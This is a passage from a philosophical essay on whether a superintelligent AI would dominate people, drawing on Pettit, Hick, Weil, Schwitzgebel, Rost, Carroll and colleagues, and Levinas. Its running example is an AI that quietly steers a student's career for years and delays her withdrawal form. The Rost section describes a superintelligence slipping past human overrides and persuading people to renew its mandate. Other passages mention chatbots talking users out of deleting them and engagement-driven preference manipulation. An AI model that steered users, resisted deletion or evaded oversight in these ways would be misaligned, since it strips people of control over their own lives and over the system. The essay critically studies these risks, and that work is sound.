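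Luck's and Sparrow's views are also closer than the premises suggest. Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular, and he wants people to see the prospect as a threat. So his argument needs premise 1 only in the sense that losing freedom is a serious loss. Luck's examples show that benefits can outweigh that loss, but not that the loss is small.

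### God at a distance

The philosopher of religion John Hick thought that people could not develop freely if God were too obviously present, and that God therefore keeps them at an "epistemic distance". *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* (1976) explains that this means the world is ambiguous and does not force God's existence on anyone. According to Peped's *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance*, Hick reasoned that if God had made people so that they could not help loving God, there would be something inauthentic about their love. The distance is not total, because people can still come to know God by freely interpreting their experience.

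The student might need some distance for a similar reason. If she had known since she was nine that a far wiser mind had a view about her career, she would have found it hard to work out her own. An AI could help to preserve her developmental independence by keeping its verdict to itself and letting her try things.

But an AI doesn't reduce its domination of a person by keeping its distance from her. A God who hides is no less powerful, and Pettit insists that people can be under someone's power without knowing it. An AI that hid would make the domination worse, because she could not contest a power she didn't know about. To avoid this, the AI would have to tell her what it could do and stay silent only about what it thought she should do. She would then have less distance from it than Hick thought people needed from God.

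*An epistemically distant God?* reports that Hick's commentators disagree about what the distance protects. Some take it to be the freedom to believe in God, and others the freedom to choose between good and evil. Hick's God also allows evil for the sake of this distance. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* reconstructs Hick's view as holding that some kinds of evil are necessary for a loving and trusting relationship between people and God. An AI with the same policy would leave people to suffer things it could have prevented.

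### Whether restraint is enough

Hick's God and a friendly AI that leaves the student alone both hold back by choice. Such restraint might be enough on the account of Niko Kolodny, the American philosopher Pettit is responding to. Kolodny thinks the main complaint in cases like slavery is about subordination, which means standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. On Pettit's reading of him, greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses it or welcomes having it, or if the weaker party submits to it with fear or gratitude. The stronger party can therefore end the subordination by holding back.

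In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that on Kolodny's view, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were entirely kind and perhaps regretted his power. A republican would say that she still needed his permission to live as she chose, and would want to change the law. Pettit also points out that Kolodny's view gives the weaker party a duty to cultivate indifference or defiance. This duty would be hard for Nora to fulfill, and harder for someone facing a superintelligence.

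Kolodny also holds that only human beings can subordinate one another. If he is right, an AI could not subordinate the student, but she might have a complaint against the people who control it.

The French philosopher Simone Weil valued restraint more than republicans do, but thought it extremely rare. *Bridging the Infinite Distance Between Us* (Claudio Michelon, Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) explains that she held that the strong carry out their will as far as they can, by "mechanical necessity". She meant this as a claim about what willing is. If the powerful held back some of their power to get what they willed, they would be both willing it and not willing it. When two people are equally powerful, each has to seek the other's agreement, which Weil calls justice. To the strong, a person with no power is only an obstacle, like a boulder in the road.

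Sometimes, though, the strong do hold back. *Simone Weil*, an article on her ideas of love and justice, explains that she called it supernatural justice when the stronger party behaves as if the two were equal and does not impose his will. Critical Legal Thinking adds that treating someone crushed by misfortune as a free agent can help her become one again. Friends also give up control. They need each other, but neither tries to rule the other or gives way just to please.

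This is more than Torvald's kindness, because it can give the weaker person back some power of her own. But Weil regarded such restraint as a break in the normal order of things, which is a good reason not to rely on it. It may be less rare in machines, since developers might train an AI to hold back routinely. And an AI that did not rank the student's possible careers would have no preference among them to renounce. She would still have to trust that the training had worked and that nobody would later reverse it.

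### A humble superintelligence

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes that a superintelligence should be humble, cautious and multilateral. His main concern is preventing human extinction, but the proposal also bears on freedom.

A humble AI takes seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who could out-argue her undergraduates about Kant but accepts that one of them may be right about a passage. She can stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees with her, and an AI could imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. A cautious AI takes a small step and waits to see how people react before it goes further. A multilateral AI seeks the approval of others, including people and superintelligences with different designs, before it acts, and does not manipulate them to get it.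 Schwitzgebel observes that if everyone acts on their own calculations, one dissenter in a hundred can bring about something that the other ninety-nine think is worse.

This AI would be good for the student to have around. It would doubt its forecast of her career and would not block her form because of that forecast alone. But she would depend on it staying humble, and she would have no remedy if it became less so.

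Other superintelligences, by contrast, could obstruct an AI that had stopped being humble. Schwitzgebel adds that one superintelligence may be able to predict another only by carrying out all of the other's reasoning, so neither could be sure how its plans would turn out. Pettit also favours several centres of power that check each other, which republicans traditionally called a mixed constitution, but in his version the people uphold the arrangement. If the AIs upheld it among themselves, they could also end it. Like the customers in the café, they would dominate everyone else as soon as each knew it had the others' support.

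Schwitzgebel also suggests that a superintelligence might view people as a nature lover views wild animals, and let them go their own sometimes painful way. One reader objected that this view could lead the superintelligence to preserve people as if they were natural beauty, whatever they thought about it, or to steer them invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

### Checks that people can operate

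A republican wants people to control the checks on an AI themselves, because a check that works only while the AI cooperates leaves them dependent on its will. Pettit discusses the same problem with the state, which protects citizens from one another but could dominate them all. He distinguishes three powers a state might have, and each suggests something people could demand of an AI.

| Power | Check on a state | Possible check on an AI |
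|---|---|---|
| To keep people in | A constitutional right to leave | The student can take her records elsewhere and manage without the AI |
| To single people out | General, stable, public laws and independent courts | The AI applies published rules to every withdrawal, and people it does not control hear appeals |
| To choose the rules as it likes | Elections, protest and challenges in court | People choose its rules and can replace it |

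Even with these checks, some decisions would go against her. Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for such cases. A citizen who objects to a new prison near her home should have good reason to think that the decision was just bad luck and didn't depend on any hostility from the authorities. The student could say the same if the AI turned down her request under rules that applied to everyone and its opinion of her made no difference.

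The people who control the AI might then dominate the student instead. Kolodny and Thomas Simpson raise this objection about citizens who control a state. Pettit answers that citizens can act together only in the ways their institutions provide for. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly avoid collisions, but this gives them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. With an AI, much depends on which powers the institutions give the majority. A majority that can only stop or replace the AI does not dominate the student, but one that can give it any order could order it to act against her.

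The simplest check is to give the AI less to control. If a human clerk processes withdrawals and the AI only gives advice, the AI cannot delay someone's form because it disapproves of their plans.

### The objection that no check would bind

All this assumes that the AI could not get round the clerk. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence that people can override and whose limited mandate they must renew at regular intervals. He assumes that it sincerely tries to carry out its mandate, but concludes that it would still dominate people, because a formal power to override it is worth little if they could not use it in practice.

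Existing checks on institutions depend on overseers who can judge performance. A central bank may be secretive, for example, but it still has to explain itself to legislators who can evaluate monetary policy, and politicians can replace its leaders. One check can make up for a weakness in another. Rost argues that if an institution were far more capable than its overseers in every relevant respect, the checks would weaken together, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge its performance.

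Rost also finds a paradox in asking a superintelligence to accept correction, since it could overcome the constraints it accepted. It might accept them because it valued being correctable, but then people would again be relying on its goodwill. Its architecture might constrain it regardless of its intelligence, but nobody has demonstrated this at the relevant level of capability. Otherwise, it would have to be less capable than the argument assumes. Rost adds that it might come to accept correction through its own reasoning, though he is unsure whether this differs from valuing being correctable.

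The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution responsible. Rost thinks that this fails when an AI's power comes simply from being more capable than humans, and that the problem needs new theory.

Part of this objection does not apply to some checks. The student can stop using an AI, and people can let its mandate lapse, without understanding its reasoning. But an AI trying to keep its position might persuade people to renew its mandate. It might not even need to persuade anyone, since Rost expects legislatures to hand over one area after another because the AI does so well. Rival AIs could warn people about each other, though he leaves open how much that would help. People who could not check the warnings would depend on whichever AI they believed.

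If the objection is right about the most capable systems, a republican who will not accept domination has to agree with Sparrow that nobody should build them. But domination comes in degrees, which Luck notes is Pettit's own view, so checks can be worth having even if a superintelligence could defeat them. An AI that controls the records can stop the student by doing nothing, but if a clerk controls them, the AI has to deceive or coerce someone and may be caught.

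## Growing up and forming values with an AI's help

A right of appeal against an AI is little use to someone who has never learned to disagree. A student who contests an AI's decision can do so because people taught her to read, asked her what she thought and took her answers seriously. On the relational view, everyone acquires independence this way, through years of depending on others. If that is right, an AI that kept away from a child would not preserve her independence, because she would not have much yet.

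### How dependence builds independence

Relational accounts of autonomy came out of a dispute among feminists. Some critics thought the ideal of autonomy suited only men, because it seemed to require people to reject relationships that many women valued. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* points out that treating women and autonomy as opposed denies women the social and political advantages of being regarded as autonomous. Feminist philosophers therefore tried to rework the idea. The essays that Mackenzie and Stoljar collected in 2000 argue that autonomy is not inherently masculine, and examine its social side.

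Mackenzie adds in *Relational autonomy* that oppression can make it harder both to develop autonomy and to exercise it. A girl whose family laughs at her opinions may never learn to trust them. A woman who trusts her own judgement may still be unable to act on it if leaving her husband would mean losing her home.

Suppose the student's father had decided before she was nine that she would go into medicine, and mocked her whenever she spent time in the workshop. An AI that stayed out of it would have left her under his influence, and that of any company with something to sell her. A child needs help before she can resist bad influences on her own. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou argue in *The Intercepted Self* that relationships with parents, friends and teachers make individuality possible, though they do not claim that all such shaping is good for people.

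If oppression has damaged a woman's autonomy and she has nowhere else to live, an AI can help her find a place without deciding whether she should leave. The relational view can seem to invite more interference than this, because a helper might decide that her choices are not really hers and override them.

A harder problem is that dependence on people usually changes with time, as parents grow old, children leave home, and friends want help in return, while an AI could be as patient and useful to the student at fifty as at nine. Schiller and colleagues also worry about assistants that anticipate a person's initiatives and act before she begins. They note that a human assistant has her own life and point of view, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's life and point of view. The case for building independence through dependence therefore supports an AI's help only if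 it leaves the person more capable.

### The child's right to an open future

Feinberg thought an adult's sovereignty took precedence over her own good, but he treated children differently. In a 1980 essay, he argued that adults hold some of a child's future rights in trust. A small girl cannot choose a career or a religion, but her parents can violate her right to choose one later by closing off her options now, in an extreme case by never letting her learn to read.

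A child's right to an open future cannot require adults to keep every option open. Professional violinists usually start young, and practice takes time they could have spent on football or chemistry. A more reasonable demand is that adults give the child a broad education, introduce her to some different ways of living, and avoid early decisions she can't reverse later.

By this standard, the AI that cultivated the student's love of violins did surprisingly little wrong, because she got into medical school and so still had that option. But the AI influenced what she wanted, and a person can have every option open while someone else has arranged which one she will prefer.

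Feinberg saw a related puzzle. To determine her own life, a child seems to need a self that can do the determining, and she cannot have made that self before she existed. He answered that self-determination has no first moment. Even a small child has a temperament and some leanings. Adults respond to these, and the resulting character lets her contribute more to the next stage of her growth than she could to the last. This growing contribution is a better guide for the AI than the list of open options. The AI could reasonably have had a large influence on the girl in the story when she was nine, but that influence should have shrunk as she grew. Instead, it was still pursuing its original plan ten years later.

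### Supporting autonomy without leaving a child alone

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which describes how adults can do this. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: competence (the experience of mastering something), relatedness (the experience of belonging), and autonomy. Autonomy here means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, so a person can be autonomous while relying on others. A girl who gladly follows her teacher's practice schedule is more autonomous than one who practises alone out of guilt.

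In this research, autonomy-supportive parents take the child's point of view seriously, explain their rules, offer real choices and let her start things herself, but they still set limits. In a 1984 experiment, Richard Koestner and colleagues asked young schoolchildren to paint a picture and keep the materials tidy. Some children heard the rules as plain orders, while others were told the reasons for them and that being messy can be fun. The children who heard only orders were less interested in painting afterwards. The study was small and the task short, and much of the research on parenting is correlational, so confident children may also make it easier for their parents to relax. Still, the experiment suggests that how an adult guides a child matters as well as how much.

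These psychologists would consider parents controlling if they show more affection when a child does what they want. On this account, the student's AI was controlling her when it responded a little more warmly to talk of wood than to talk of biology, even though it never gave her an order.

### Appropriate relationships with an AI

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three needs to AI. In a long relationship, an AI affects both what a user wants and how she judges its help, but designers usually treat her goals as fixed before she uses the system. Kirk and colleagues expect people to feel that they are in a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, when neither is easy to replace, and when past conversations influence later ones. Memory and personalisation strengthen all three conditions, whether or not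 the AI feels anything.

One danger is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for some short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of their long-term well-being. An AI might do this by flattering users or by trying to talk them out of deleting it, as chatbots on the companion app Replika have done.

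The student's AI has no such motive, but it still faces conflicts in meeting the three needs. Doing her accounts would satisfy her today, but making her struggle with them might leave her more competent. It could help her choose among suppliers when she has too many to consider, but choices should remain, as Kirk and colleagues put it, "authentically our own". If it is such good company that she stops seeing the other apprentices, she may feel less lonely but have fewer friends. Kirk and colleagues present these as dilemmas and do not claim to have a formula for settling them.

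In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues use four values from human relationships to try to determine when a relationship with an AI assistant is at least not inappropriate.

- *Benefit*: its burdens should not consistently outweigh what it does for her.
- *Flourishing*: it should leave room for her to grow into the person she wants to be.
- *Autonomy*: it should not exploit her attachment to influence what she believes or chooses.
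- *Care*: whoever makes her dependent on the assistant takes on some responsibility for her needs.

The last of these accepts dependence but attaches duties to it. In one of their examples, a visually impaired man decides not to register for a programme that would help him get around his city, because his AI assistant already does so. If the developer then drops the feature, he is left without either form of help. Nobody wronged him by letting him depend on the assistant, but the developer owed him some commitment to keep the feature working, or at least help when it stopped.

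Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human relationships has limits. A friend who manipulates the student risks her anger and the loss of her respect. They argue that an AI is invulnerable to these sanctions, which makes the relationship more unequal than most friendships. They also warn against "frictionless" relationships. A companion that always agrees with her, unlike a person with demands of their own, gives her no reason to question her assumptions, and she may come to expect the same agreement from people.

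### Companions that never refuse

Rini (2023) argues in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* that the danger lies in giving orders. She starts from Kant's idea that an autonomous person governs herself by reasons, and draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children learn to do so. Piaget watched boys playing marbles and found that the younger ones treated the rules as commands from above, but kept forgetting some and inventing others. The older boys negotiated the rules among themselves and followed them far better. Piaget concluded that autonomy appears only in relationships where each side can make demands of the other.

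A person who can give orders never has to explain why she wants something, so she gets less practice at asking herself whether it makes sense. Parents of small children are tempted to rely on orders, but wise parents gradually move from commanding to negotiating. A chatbot resembles someone who might object, but companies make it obliging to help it sell. Rini fears that years of commanding a chatbot would leave people unable to control their own impulses.

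The marble games are weak evidence for this because the boys who negotiated were also older, and older children remember rules better. The games also don't show that adults who already govern themselves would lose that ability by giving orders to machines. But the mechanism is plausible, and the student could test it on herself by noticing whether she still gives reasons when nobody asks for them.

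Rini's remedy is for people to treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting disagreement and demanding reasons. She admits that this exposes users to manipulation by the companies behind the chatbots, but replies that a car salesman's customers face the same risk and can argue back. The comparison is less reassuring with an AI that can out-argue the student in favour of any position.

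An AI can treat the student's decision as final and still argue with her about it, so respecting her decision need not make it the obliging companion Rini worries about. It can also refuse some requests, such as writing to her parents that she is still in medical school. But it probably cannot offer her the equality that Piaget's older boys had with one another, because it either does as she asks or knows much more than she does. She may learn more about reciprocity from another apprentice who needs the band saw when she does.

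Rini also draws on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that social forces determine much of what people do. He argued that people could regain some control by studying those forces and deciding together how to direct them. Machine learning threatens this hope because a system may predict and steer people in ways that nobody can understand. But Durkheim also allowed that someone who carries out an order she does not fully understand can still be free if she understands why she should follow it. Rini extends this idea to machine learning, where people would keep control of what the systems are for. The student might then still govern herself while relying on advice she cannot check, as long as she has a real say in the AI's aims.

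### When a value is a person's own

None of this settles whether the student's love of violins is her own. By Christman's historical test, that depends on whether she would have resisted the way it developed, had she paid attention to the process while in a fit state to reflect. The best argument for such a test comes from cases of manipulation. The American philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two academics, Ann, who made herself hard-working over many years, and Beth, who was easy-going until brainwashers gave her Ann's values overnight at her dean's request. Because both now approve of their own diligence, a historical test can distinguish them but a theory based only on their present attitudes can't.

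Other cases count against historical tests. In one of Mele's, a goddess called Diana knows all the laws of nature. She creates an embryo because she foresees that it will become a man, Ernie, who will do a certain deed thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, and nobody brainwashes him or interferes with his reflection. He therefore passes these tests, yet the deed still seems to be part of Diana's plan.

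Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, describes four versions of a man named Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Each case is so like the next that it is hard to say where Plum becomes responsible, and Pereboom concludes that he never does.

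Mele and Pereboom devised these cases for debates about free will and moral responsibility, and a value might be someone's own even if she does not deserve praise or blame for acting on it. But the student's upbringing resembles Plum's in the third version, and an AI that could predict where her reflection would lead resembles Diana. One response is to accept that Ernie's values are his own whatever Diana intended, and that the student's are hers for the same reason. This is consistent, but it would leave developmental independence with very little content, since a sufficiently skilful designer could never violate it.

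It seems better to ask what the person or AI influencing her would have done if she had responded differently. Her grandfather played his fiddle because he liked playing it. If she had been bored, he would have gone on playing and she would have gone outside. The AI was aiming at a result, so if the recordings had bored her, it would have tried a visit to a workshop, or a different tone of voice, until something worked. What she came to love depended on her own responses when her grandfather played, but hardly at all when the AI was involved. In this respect the AI's help with her tastes is like the top-up to a million dollars.

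Asking this question also leads to a sensible verdict on Diana, who would presumably have made a different embryo if this one had been going to disappoint her. The test counts against some human parents too, such as a father who tries one tactic after another until his son wants to be a lawyer, and that seems right. It need not count against a music teacher who tries a livelier piece when the first one doesn't interest her pupil, provided she would let the pupil give up. And if the student had asked the AI to keep trying until she enjoyed running, the AI would be carrying out her own plan by persisting.

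### Judging a life by values that the AI has changed

A designer who wants to avoid this kind of steering has to give the AI some other goal. The usual one is to satisfy the person's preferences, but if the AI can change those preferences, the designer has to decide which ones should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions so that the person's way of evaluating events can change, partly because of what the AI does. The paper then compares eight possible goals and finds a flaw in each.

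In an invented example, a student values a quiet life at 5 and a busy one at 2. If an AI left her alone, she would have the quiet life and keep these values. If it influenced her, she would have the busy life and come to value a quiet life at 1 and a busy one at 9.

| Values used to score the two lives | Quiet life, no influence | Busy life, after influence |
|---|---|---|
| Those she would hold in each life | 5 | 9 |
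| Those she holds now | 5 | 2 |
| Those she would hold after influence | 1 | 9 |

If the AI judges each life by the values she would hold while living it, influencing her gets 9 points and not influencing her gets 5, and she would sincerely agree afterwards. But this goal rewards the AI for making her easier to please, whatever she thinks of the idea today. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, who does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories. The first exposure loses 100 points by his original values, but each later one earns 100 by the values he has acquired, so any system that looks at least three steps ahead scores higher by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly have a goal of this kind.

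Scoring both lives by her present values reverses the result: the life with the AI's influence scores 2, and the life without it scores 5. That protects her from this change but may also hold her to values she would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted while he still approved of his unhealthy habits of thought, so it encourages them. Scoring by present values can even favour influence that the person will regret. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI motivates him to become one. He finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps urging him on because it still counts only his old ambition.

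One could forbid a child's AI to change her values from what they would have become without it. This would stop the AI from steering her into a busy life, but it would also rule out violin lessons she asked for, if they would teach her to care about things she can't yet hear. Many people go to tutors and therapists because they want to change. The AI could instead aim for a life that is good by the values she would have developed without it. That allows for natural growth, but the AI would not help her grow in ways she could not have managed alone. An AI that considers only the next moment can still harm her, as clickbait does. One could also choose a single privileged set of values, as Yudkowsky does with what people would want if they knew more, but someone would have to decide which set is right.

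The most promising of the eight permits influence only if the result is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of values she could come to hold. The busy life fails because it scores 2 by her present values, while being left alone scores 5. The lessons could pass. Suppose life with them scores 6 and life without them scores 5 by her present values, and the scores are 8 and 4 by the values the lessons would give her. The lessons are then an improvement by both sets of values.

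Carroll and colleagues admit that this rule may permit almost nothing when a person's possible selves disagree. The rule also gives a veto to possible selves that nobody needs to take seriously. For example, if the AI could turn the student into someone who despised music, that possible self could block her lessons.

Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's figures also fit a different story, in which the influence seems welcome. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that preferences show how a person ranks options but not why. A score of 9 looks the same whether she reconsidered her life or gave in to pressure. Edelman, Tan and colleagues want AI systems to represent values together with the reasons behind them, so that a system can tell a change she would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. They describe this work as still mostly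 theoretical, and the distinction may be hard to draw if an AI that shapes her values also shapes her reflection.

Carroll and colleagues' model also cannot directly express a person's preferences about changes to her own preferences. The student might value a busy life at only 2 and still want to become someone who enjoys it. Or she might refuse to let anyone try to change her tastes, however happy the result would make her. An AI that respected her independence as she develops would also have to ask whether she wants her tastes changed. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of whose preferences count.

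### Influences that a person can reject

Developmental independence can require that the AI's influence be slow, visible, varied and open to rejection. It cannot mean growing up without influence, and no single score will identify the good influences.

Slow change gives a person time to notice it and object, but this helps only if she can see what is going on. Slowness is the least reliable of these protections, since the student's AI also changed her slowly, over ten years.

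For a nine-year-old, visibility mostly means that her parents know what the AI is encouraging and why. As she gets older, the AI should tell her directly. It should not have a particular career in mind for her, so that she has something like the distance that Hick thought people needed from God. It could then explain why it played her a recording, and it would have no judgment about her future to disclose.

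Varied influences matter to a child because she can compare the ones that disagree. Her grandfather, a sceptical aunt and a good biology teacher will each influence her differently, without coordinating. One AI that talks with her all day could outweigh them, and if it talks with every other child too, her friends may have few different views to offer. The AI should therefore often encourage her to talk to other people, including people who will tell her that it is wrong.

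She can reject an influence only if the AI would let the matter drop. If she had lost interest in wood at twelve and taken up beetles, it should have helped her with beetles just as warmly and not tried to steer her back to violins. She must also be able to stop relying on the AI in practice, so it should not be the only one who knows how to run her life. And if she asks at nineteen why she loves violins, it should be able to show her which recordings it played her, when, and what it would have done if she had not liked them.

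## Whether understanding a person reduces their otherness

An AI that can tell the student how she came to love violins may know her better than she knows herself. Even if it never steers her again, she may dislike the thought that another mind has worked her out. She fears for her otherness, meaning that she is a separate subject and more than anyone else's idea of her. Some twentieth-century French-language philosophers thought that understanding a person in itself takes something from her. Iris Murdoch, an Irish-born novelist and philosopher, thought that people more often wrong one another by understanding too little.

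### Comprehension as a kind of taking

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that to comprehend a thing is to fit it under an idea one already has. A gardener who recognises an object in the grass as a spade knows what it is for and counts it among the things he can use. Levinas accepted treating tools this way, but in *Totality and Infinity* (1961) he objected that Western philosophy had usually treated people the same way. Philosophers looked for something general, such as reason or history, that covered both the thinker and the other person, and so made the other person one more item in a world the thinker had already arranged.

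According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, we can see another person as we see an object, but we can't fully know her. Unlike an object, she speaks to us, and pleads or commands. Her approach interrupts what we are doing and makes us account for ourselves. Levinas calls this the encounter with a "face", by which he means the way she exceeds any idea we have of her.

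Levinas thought that people could not meet without some understanding of each other. In a 1951 essay, *Is Ontology Fundamental?*, he wrote that comprehending someone and speaking to her happen together. But he worried about comprehension as a form of control. Eldred (1997), in *Excursus*, quotes the essay's line about finding a place where a human being ceases "to offer himself to our powers".

Suppose an AI has predicted for months that a student will leave medicine. When she tells it she is leaving, it can record the remark as confirmation. On Levinas's view, she has also addressed the AI, and it owes her a reply however accurately it predicted what she would say.

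Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, turned a similar suspicion into a political demand. In *Poetics of Relation* (1990), he noticed that the French word for understanding, *comprendre*, contains *prendre*, to take, and he associated it with hands grabbing what is around them. He had in mind a colonial history in which Europeans accepted other peoples only after measuring them on a European scale. In response, he claimed a right to opacity for everyone. Something is opaque, in his sense, if it cannot be reduced to somebody else's terms, even if it is not hidden. He thought people could like one another and build things together without removing this opacity.

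Levinas says that understanding the student cannot capture what makes her another person, and Glissant adds that she may refuse to be understood even where understanding is possible. Glissant was also content not to understand parts of his own identity. If an AI offered to explain to the student why she always quarrels with her sister, on Glissant's view she would not be foolish or cowardly to decline.

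### Looking again

Murdoch's best-known example, from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), concerns a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile, but hides this and behaves beautifully towards her. Then the woman reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the girl as spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than childish. Murdoch asks us to suppose that love or justice moves the woman, and that she is not just talking herself into a comfortable opinion.

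The older woman knew her daughter-in-law poorly because she had been thinking about herself. Murdoch, quoted by Rosenhagen, describes love as "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real". On Murdoch's view, we discover that someone is other by paying close attention to her.

The American philosopher David Velleman built on this in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999). He thinks that to love someone is to appreciate her value as a person, and that this appreciation lowers the lover's emotional defences against her. Following Kant, he locates that value in her capacity to care about things for reasons. The lover sees her value through traits such as her walk and her jokes, but he does not love her because those traits are better than other people's. If he did, he would have reason to replace her with someone funnier. If Velleman is right, knowing all of the student's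 traits would neither guarantee that an AI appreciated *her* nor prevent it from doing so.

Rosenhagen argues in *Murdochian Presentationalism, Autonomy, and the Ideal Lovers' Pledge* that a lover cannot help protect his beloved's autonomy until he knows what she values, which options she thinks she has, and which fears and old hurts move her against her own judgement. He should still expect never to understand her completely. He may see no point in one of her projects and support it anyway because it matters to her, which is close to Ebels-Duggan's idea of love as sharing ends. Rosenhagen prefers to think of such a couple as in harmony, like different notes that fit together, and rejects the popular picture of two people merging into one.

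The student would worry about the part of Rosenhagen's proposal in which lovers help each other find and remove influences they would not endorse. For example, a man may take offence at a harmless remark because someone else once hurt him with similar words, and noticing this can free him. An AI that helped the student in this way would have opinions about which of her motives were really hers, and might try to remove the others. The lovers are partly protected because each helps the other, which the student could hardly do for an AI. Rosenhagen warns that someone who gives such help but accepts none may create dependence.

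### Derrida's objection

Levinas was partly arguing against Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that we recognise another person as a second self, similar to us and in charge of her own conscious life. Levinas thought this made her too much like the person looking at her. In *Violence and Metaphysics* (1964), Jacques Derrida replied that she could be other only as a second self. A stone differs from the student in many ways, but nobody wrongs a stone by summing it up. She counts as another person only because the world appears to her too, and we have to understand that much about her before we can owe her anything on account of her otherness. Husserl had also insisted that nobody has anyone else's experiences at first hand, so seeing her as a second self already involves seeing that part of her is out of reach.

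Levinas accepted that we can and do recognise others as selves like us, but denied that this accounts for all of their difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also objected that such recognition leaves out the fact that the other person addresses me. His position is compatible with Derrida's if Derrida has shown that some understanding is necessary and Levinas that it is not enough.

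Derrida's point matters in practice for an AI. If it declined on principle to understand the student, it might see a refused withdrawal form as a delay and would not know that the refusal humiliates her. An AI may also have to work harder than a human to understand people, because humans learn a good deal about others by analogy with themselves, and nobody knows how well that analogy would work for an AI.

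If some understanding is necessary, the claim that understanding people reduces them needs qualification. It combines four claims, which are true to different degrees: that concepts always distort a person, that someone who thinks they fully understand her stops listening, that explaining her replaces speaking to her, and that knowledge gives power over her.

### Whether concepts always distort a person

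A concept can leave things out without distorting them. If the student is left-handed, calling her left-handed is accurate, even though it leaves out nearly everything about her. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example used concepts both before and after she looked again at her daughter-in-law, and the later ones fitted better. Rosenhagen gives an example of concepts that do distort, in which a man called Sid sorts people into the useful, the exploitable and the threateningly smart. These labels mislead because they are based on his own needs.

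An AI could have better labels than Sid's. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers people's motives from what they do on their computers. Language models first write plain observations from screenshots, for example, that someone asked for a more theoretical draft and then called it pretentious. Another model uses each day's observations to guess at motives, then connects those guesses across several days. Nine people let the system record their screens for at least four days, then rated its statements alongside those of an earlier method that mostly reports facts and preferences.

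| Average rating, from −3 to +3 | Inferred motives | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| The statement reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| The statement is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. In a second group of twelve, one participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the conclusions. These groups are small, and the participants rated themselves. People also easily accept descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave a whole class the same personality sketch, and most of the students thought it fitted them. So the ratings show that participants recognised themselves in the statements, but not that the system had found their real motives.

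In the most instructive mistake, the system detected that a man's frequent cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that anything was wrong, though he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much. The system had the facts right but judged them wrongly. Another participant complained that the system had observed her only during spring break, so it described what she was like that week.

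Both are ordinary errors that better concepts or longer observation could correct. They do not show that concepts always distort, but Levinas can rely on the weaker claim that no set of concepts, however good, amounts to the person. An AI could accept that claim and still describe her truthfully.

### When a finished picture stops the knower from listening

This danger is real, and an accurate model does not remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is 99% sure the student is leaving medicine because a patient's death frightened her. She tells it that the death has nothing to do with it. People sometimes miss their own motives, so the AI thinks she would say this 10% of the time even if the death were the reason, and 90% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should now be

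(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.92

The AI has correctly taken her words into account and is still nearly certain that she is wrong about herself. If it had started out 90% sure, her denial would have brought it down to 50%. So the better the AI knows her in general, the less any one thing she says will change its estimate.

The problem is worse if the AI expects frightened people to deny their fear 95% of the time. The student's denial then makes it slightly *more* confident that she is afraid, and she can no longer correct it by speaking. Rosenhagen, drawing on the philosopher Anil Gupta's account of experience, calls a view "pathologically insensitive to experience" if any possible experience would fit it. An AI open to correction should therefore be able to say beforehand which words or actions from the student would count against its opinion of her.

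More data would help only up to a point, because the AI would sort the new data with the same concepts. EBSCO's *Totality and Infinity by E. Levinas* explains that for Levinas, criticism of one's categories has to come from another person, who calls one's thinking into question. Designers can easily leave this out. Zhao and colleagues' system works only upwards, from observations to conclusions, though they suggest that a later version might also work downwards, using its conclusions to re-examine how it had grouped the observations or even what it had noticed. That would be something like the mother-in-law's second look. The cook's objection could then lead the system to re-examine what the cooking meant to him.

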